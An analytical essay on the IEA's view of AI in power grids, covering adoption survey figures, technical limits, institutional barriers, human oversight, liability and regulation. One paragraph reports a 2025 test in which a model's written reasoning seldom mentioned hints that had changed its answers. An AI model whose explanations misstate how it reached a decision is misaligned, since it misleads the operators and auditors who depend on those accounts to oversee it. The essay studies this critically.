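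Check Point's count has hardly changed in the meantime. Check Point (2026) reports an average of 1,968 weekly attacks per organisation across all industries in 2025, and attributes the growth since 2023 to automation and AI. Check Point's *March 2026 Cyber Threat Landscape Shows No Relief as Ransomware Rebounds* gives an average of 1,995 for that month, down 5% from a year earlier. Attackers were using more AI by then, so a rise or fall in blocked attempts is a poor measure of the danger from AI.

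### What the IEA recommends

The IEA considers AI-enabled defences that respond quickly to threats "critical" for the energy sector. It also recommends training, threat mapping (working out which systems attackers are likely to target, and how) and sharing expertise. Its 2025-2026 programme includes a special report on AI and energy security, in which the IEA planned to treat AI and cybersecurity as an emerging issue.

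Traffic between a control room and its substations is repetitive, which suits AI-enabled defence because a model can learn the normal pattern and flag departures from it. False alarms are the main difficulty. A system that checks a million messages a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000 would give staff 100 false alarms daily. Automatic responses, such as disconnecting a suspicious device, are also riskier on a grid than in an office. Disconnecting a substation controller during a storm could leave the operator unable to see or switch part of the grid.

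The evidence supports upskilling. In a survey that the IEA cited in 2023, 62% of respondents at utilities either did not believe that their organisation had the skills and tools to protect itself or did not know whether it did. US power utilities offered cybersecurity staff an average of $81,800 a year in 2021 and 2022, while finance and insurance companies offered more than $100,000. Unless utilities pay more, some of the people they train will probably leave for banks. Many utilities have instead hired outside security firms, and have so far mostly avoided serious effects on customers. Buying AI-enabled defences could increase this reliance on outside vendors, which the IEA names as a weakness.

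In its 2023 commentary, the IEA was more specific than in Box 5.1 about who should act. It called on governments and regulators to assign responsibilities, monitor progress and support small utilities, for which the fixed costs of security are a greater burden. It also called for plans to respond to and recover from disruptions, which Box 5.1 does not cover. A grid's plan has to include enough trained people to run substations by hand when operators cannot trust the computers.

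## How fast to adopt AI, and under whose control

The IEA wants grid companies to adopt AI faster, above all in real-time operation, where they use it least. Its figures come from a survey of grid operators in 13 countries (seven in Europe, four in Asia, Australia and the United States). In 2024, only 23% of respondents used AI in real-time operation, while 54% used it to plan grid development and nearly 70% used it for maintenance and for planning how to use their equipment. Around 30% used image recognition, and 8% used generative AI to diagnose faults.

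The IEA doesn't give the number of respondents with these results, but the percentages suggest there were 13, one for each country. Three out of 13 is 23%, seven is 54%, nine is 69%, four is 31% and one is 8%. Thirteen is the smallest number that fits all five percentages, and the next is 26. If there were 13, the 23% represents three companies, including RTE and Elia, and one more user would have raised the share to 31%. Even if the IEA had picked the 13 at random, three users would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 54%. It doesn't say how it picked them, and companies that answer questions about AI may be keener on it than most.

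The gap between maintenance and real-time operation is harder to dismiss, because the same companies answered both questions. Nine use AI for maintenance and three use it in real-time operation, so at least six use it for maintenance but not in the control room. Those that use it in real time mostly forecast demand, renewable output and imbalances. Some companies told the IEA that they avoid AI in real-time operation altogether or allow it only to advise a human operator. The IEA does not describe any respondent that lets AI switch equipment without a human operator.

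The East Asian examples follow the same pattern. KEPCO in Korea uses AI to plan its energy supply, choose sites and predict wind speeds, and TEPCO in Japan uses it to analyse images of its equipment. The State Grid Corporation of China goes further and uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, to optimise schedules and "operation modes". The IEA classes this as planning, but if "operation modes" covers which lines and plants are in service, the software influences how much margin the control room has the next day.

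The IEA's own figures don't support its claim that AI has its greatest impact in short-term operation, and that the low use there therefore matters most. The largest sum it gives for grids, 300 billion dollars of investment, comes from longer-lived equipment, where most respondents already use AI. By comparison, the new lines that dynamic line rating could replace would cost 35-52 billion dollars. The 300 billion figure is shaky, but the IEA offers no better comparison.

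### What the models still get wrong

Some of the reluctance has technical causes. The IEA warns that AI systems often disregard physical laws. A model might, for example, predict 300 MW flowing into a substation and 320 MW flowing out, with no generator there. Developers can check each answer against the network equations, and they can also build those equations into the training. IBM Research has set up a working group, GridFM, on models pre-trained on optimal power flow, the calculation of the cheapest way to run power plants within the network's limits. Newer language models can also run a power-flow program and revise a proposal that fails. This problem has eased, although a physically possible action can still be a bad one.

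Regulations also require event reports that document why operators made their decisions. Suppose a model advises turning down one wind farm but not its neighbour, and the owner demands a reason. The IEA says that current AI systems cannot explain their decisions in writing. This is out of date for language models, which easily write clear explanations, though it is less certain that those explanations match what actually produced the decision. In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints that changed its answers, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Later models may do better, but an auditor would need evidence of that. Many grid models are small, specialised programs that produce only numbers, and if a language model explains those numbers afterwards, its explanation may be a guess.

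Another weakness is that training data may not cover how the grid now behaves. Records from 2015 to 2022, for example, may include no case of thousands of home batteries starting to charge within the same minute because the price fell. Simulation can fill some of the gaps. Spencer and Singh describe how developers train robots in simulation and then fine-tune them in the real world, and grid companies can do something similar. But engineers can't simulate behaviour they don't know about, so better models only partly solve the problem.

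The IEA also finds few benchmarks or industry standards for validating an AI decision in real time. If a line is overloading and a tool advises opening a circuit breaker within three minutes, staff may have time to simulate that step, but they have no settled standard for how often the tool must have been right before they rely on it. As a start, RTE has helped to organise competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs operate a simulated grid. Progress in AI can make validation harder, because each update gives the operator a different model to test.

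### Are the barriers mainly institutional?

Despite these limits, the IEA calls the barriers in grid operation "predominantly institutional rather than technical". It blames a cautious culture, a shortage of people who understand both power systems and AI, and too little knowledge sharing. It also says that regulators offer few incentives to use grids better, struggle to evaluate new technology and provide no structured route from a pilot project to standard practice. Its main evidence is that most grid operators have been slow to adopt dynamic line rating, despite its proven benefits.

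Line rating is a poor test of this claim because it doesn't need AI, and an engineer can check the result with a formula and confirm it with a sensor. Its slow spread is good evidence that institutions hold back sound technology, but AI that acts on a grid has not yet been shown to be equally sound.

The survey also counts against the claim. Companies with the same regulators and shortage of specialists use AI widely for maintenance but rarely in real time. A general resistance to innovation would have held back both uses. The obvious difference is that a maintenance planner can spend a week checking a recommendation, while control-room staff may have minutes. Culture and regulation may also be stricter in the control room, but largely because mistakes there are harder to catch.

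The IEA's two positions are compatible when the applications are considered separately. For image recognition and forecasting, the technology works and institutions are probably the main obstacle. For software that acts on live equipment, the technical limits are serious enough to justify much of the delay. Some barriers are both institutional and technical. For example, the duty to document decisions is a regulation, but removing it would not make a model's decisions easier to explain.

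One institutional barrier to adoption is how regulated utilities make money. In many countries, they earn an approved return on what they invest in equipment, which Spencer and Singh say encourages them to build things instead of buying software. At a return of 7%, a utility earns 3.5 million dollars a year on a new line costing 50 million, but only 35,000 dollars a year on sensors and software costing 500,000, even if they free as much capacity as the line adds.

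### The price of a mistake and the price of waiting

A grid company has good reason to judge an AI tool by its effect on the risk of a large blackout. Suppose a tool saves 5 million euros a year in congestion costs, and a large blackout would cost 1 billion. If the tool raises the chance of a blackout by half a percentage point a year, the expected loss cancels the whole saving. That is one extra blackout every 200 years, which no pilot project could detect. If the tool makes blackouts less likely, the same calculation favours using it, but a pilot couldn't detect that reduction either.

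Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*, questioned 15 Nordic control-room operators. The operators said that a more volatile grid requires more active balancing, and they saw automation as essential. They also worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Past experience with outdated systems and too many tools had made them hesitant. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but the answers suggest that some of the caution comes from experience with bad software rather than a dislike of change.

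The IEA accepts that caution is "understandable for critical infrastructure", but argues that it leaves some of AI's most valuable contributions unused. Congestion already costs billions a year, and new lines will not relieve it soon. Topbaş, citing the agency's 2026 figures, reports that the world's grid capacity must grow by at least 30% by 2035, which means adding or renewing about 25 million km of lines. Slow permits, supply bottlenecks, labour shortages and rising equipment costs hinder that work. Present methods also carry risks. Less than three weeks after *Energy and AI* came out, Spain and Portugal lost power when voltages rose out of control, and investigators did not blame AI.

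These are good reasons to use existing lines better, but not to hurry AI into control rooms, because the IEA hasn't estimated how much of the congestion cost AI could remove beyond what sensors and conventional software can. Without that estimate, nobody can weigh the cost of waiting against the risk of a mistake.

### What the IEA recommends and what it leaves open

The IEA calls for keeping the safeguards that critical infrastructure needs while accelerating AI adoption "where appropriate". It says that accountability requires clear human oversight, and that engineers must be able to understand the data and assumptions behind an AI recommendation before they act on it.

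Most of the IEA's practical advice is about staff and their skills. Grid companies could form teams that combine power engineers with data scientists, as the Portuguese utility EDP has done to build tools for predictive maintenance and flexibility. Operators need training in both AI and power systems, and regulators need new skills, including in cybersecurity. The IEA admits that regulated utilities may struggle to compete for AI specialists, whereas oil and gas companies offer salaries much closer to those of technology firms.

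The IEA also suggests rewarding grid companies for making better use of existing capacity while they maintain reliability standards. That condition matters because the easiest way to carry more power is to run with a smaller safety margin. Regulatory sandboxes could bring tools to market sooner by letting companies test new products under supervision with some rules relaxed. The IEA cites those in the United Kingdom and Singapore. It also wants regulators to re-examine certification and adjust it "where feasible and beneficial".

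The IEA doesn't specify which actions AI may take alone. "Clear human oversight" could mean that staff approve each action, watch and can stop it, or read a log the next day. A person can approve a change in a power plant's output ten minutes ahead, but not each correction that a battery makes within a second. The IEA evidently doesn't want a person to approve everything, since in its example of voltage control the AI system adjusts transformers automatically, and the agency counts less manual intervention as a benefit. A usable rule would have to sort actions by how fast they must happen and how easily staff can undo them. Staff can reverse a wrong transformer setting within minutes, but cutting power to a hospital may do lasting harm at once.

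The IEA also does not set a test that an AI system must pass before it is adopted. For a forecasting tool, this is a small omission, because a company can run it beside the old tool for a year and compare their errors. Emergencies are too rare to test a system this way. Even if it handled 50 of them without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. Simulations can provide more test cases, but they are useful only to the extent that the simulator resembles the grid.

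It is also unclear who would be liable for bad AI advice. If staff accept an AI recommendation to load a line more heavily and the line sags into a tree, the blame could fall on the grid company, the vendor or the person who clicked "accept". Without a clear rule, human oversight may make control-room staff answerable for advice they had no time to check. Governments would have to settle this, but the IEA doesn't ask them to. Its comparison of AI policies in 20 economies covers research funding, data centres, chips and energy reporting, but has no column for AI in control rooms.

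### The IEA's position in 2026

In their 2026 follow-up, Spencer and Singh put less weight on culture and more on data, money and skills. Data on outages, demand and equipment condition is scattered across old systems, and companies rarely share it. Only an estimated 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart, so many local networks lack the data AI would need to estimate their voltages. The European Union now requires free access to consumption data through standard interfaces, while the US Department of Energy promotes AI for planning, permitting and operating grids.

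Spencer and Singh also note that grid operators have legal duties to secure their operational technology, which limit both data sharing and the use of AI in real-time control. They list these duties as a barrier but don't say whether governments should relax them. Some of these limits are worth keeping because attackers could exploit new connections. The chapter doesn't return to the 2025 warnings about physical laws and unexplained decisions, and it doesn't mention human oversight.

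Energy companies named a lack of digital skills as their greatest barrier to adopting AI in a 2025 IEA employment survey. Limited knowledge of what AI can be used for, data protection and cost also ranked above resistance to change. This weakens the IEA's earlier emphasis on a cautious culture, but the survey covered the whole energy sector, not control rooms in particular. The published answers include no category for doubts about the tools' reliability, so the survey doesn't measure how much technical limits matter. Many companies hire AI consultants to make up for missing skills, but Spencer and Singh warn that these consultants often know little about energy markets and regulation.

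In September, the IEA's *Modernising Grids in the Age of Electricity* again addressed AI in the control room. By Nordqvist's account, the agency sees AI as an assistant for forecasting, inspections and simulations, and puts monitoring and reliable data ahead of more advanced applications. Human operators remain responsible for the security of the system and must be able to intervene. This is clearer than the 2025 wording because it specifies who is responsible. But the requirement that operators be able to intervene still leaves room for AI that acts, since they could simply ignore a tool that only advises.

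The IEA report's headline estimate is that existing grids could connect up to 330 GW of additional generation, storage and demand through three methods that don't require AI: dynamic line rating, power-flow controllers that steer electricity towards emptier lines, and switching that rearranges the network. Connecting the same amount by expanding the grid would cost about 100 billion dollars, or roughly 300 million per gigawatt. The 2025 estimate for line rating implies the same cost per gigawatt, so the IEA has probably reused its cost assumption. However, the 2025 total of 175 GW measured extra transmission capacity rather than new connections.

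Nordqvist adds an example from northern England, where National Grid says power-flow controllers are releasing more than 2 GW of capacity. The company projected savings of about £390 million over seven years. It has also worked on software to coordinate the controllers. AI might improve that coordination, but the capacity comes from the hardware.

### Bodies that set rules

The European Union's AI Act partly addresses some of the questions that the IEA leaves open. It classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. This probably covers a system that protects lines from overload, but not an ordinary demand forecast. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test for accuracy and robustness, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that people can override or stop it. Breaches can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide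 turnover. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The Act doesn't set a required level of accuracy for grid tools or specify who compensates customers after a blackout.

The reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) are legally binding on grid operators in the United States and much of Canada. Companies must staff the control-room posts that affect reliability with people who hold a NERC certificate, so they can't hand such a post to an AI agent. Transmission operators must also ensure that somebody assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. These requirements apply whatever software the control room uses, but they don't specify how much the person in charge may delegate to a program.

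The most detailed advice on AI itself came in December 2025 from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied agencies, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise companies to test AI away from live equipment, keep a person involved in important decisions, and retain a way to run the plant if the AI fails. They prefer designs that send data out to the AI without giving it a route back into the control network, and they say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology. The guidance is voluntary, but it is specific enough for a grid company to write into a contract with a vendor.
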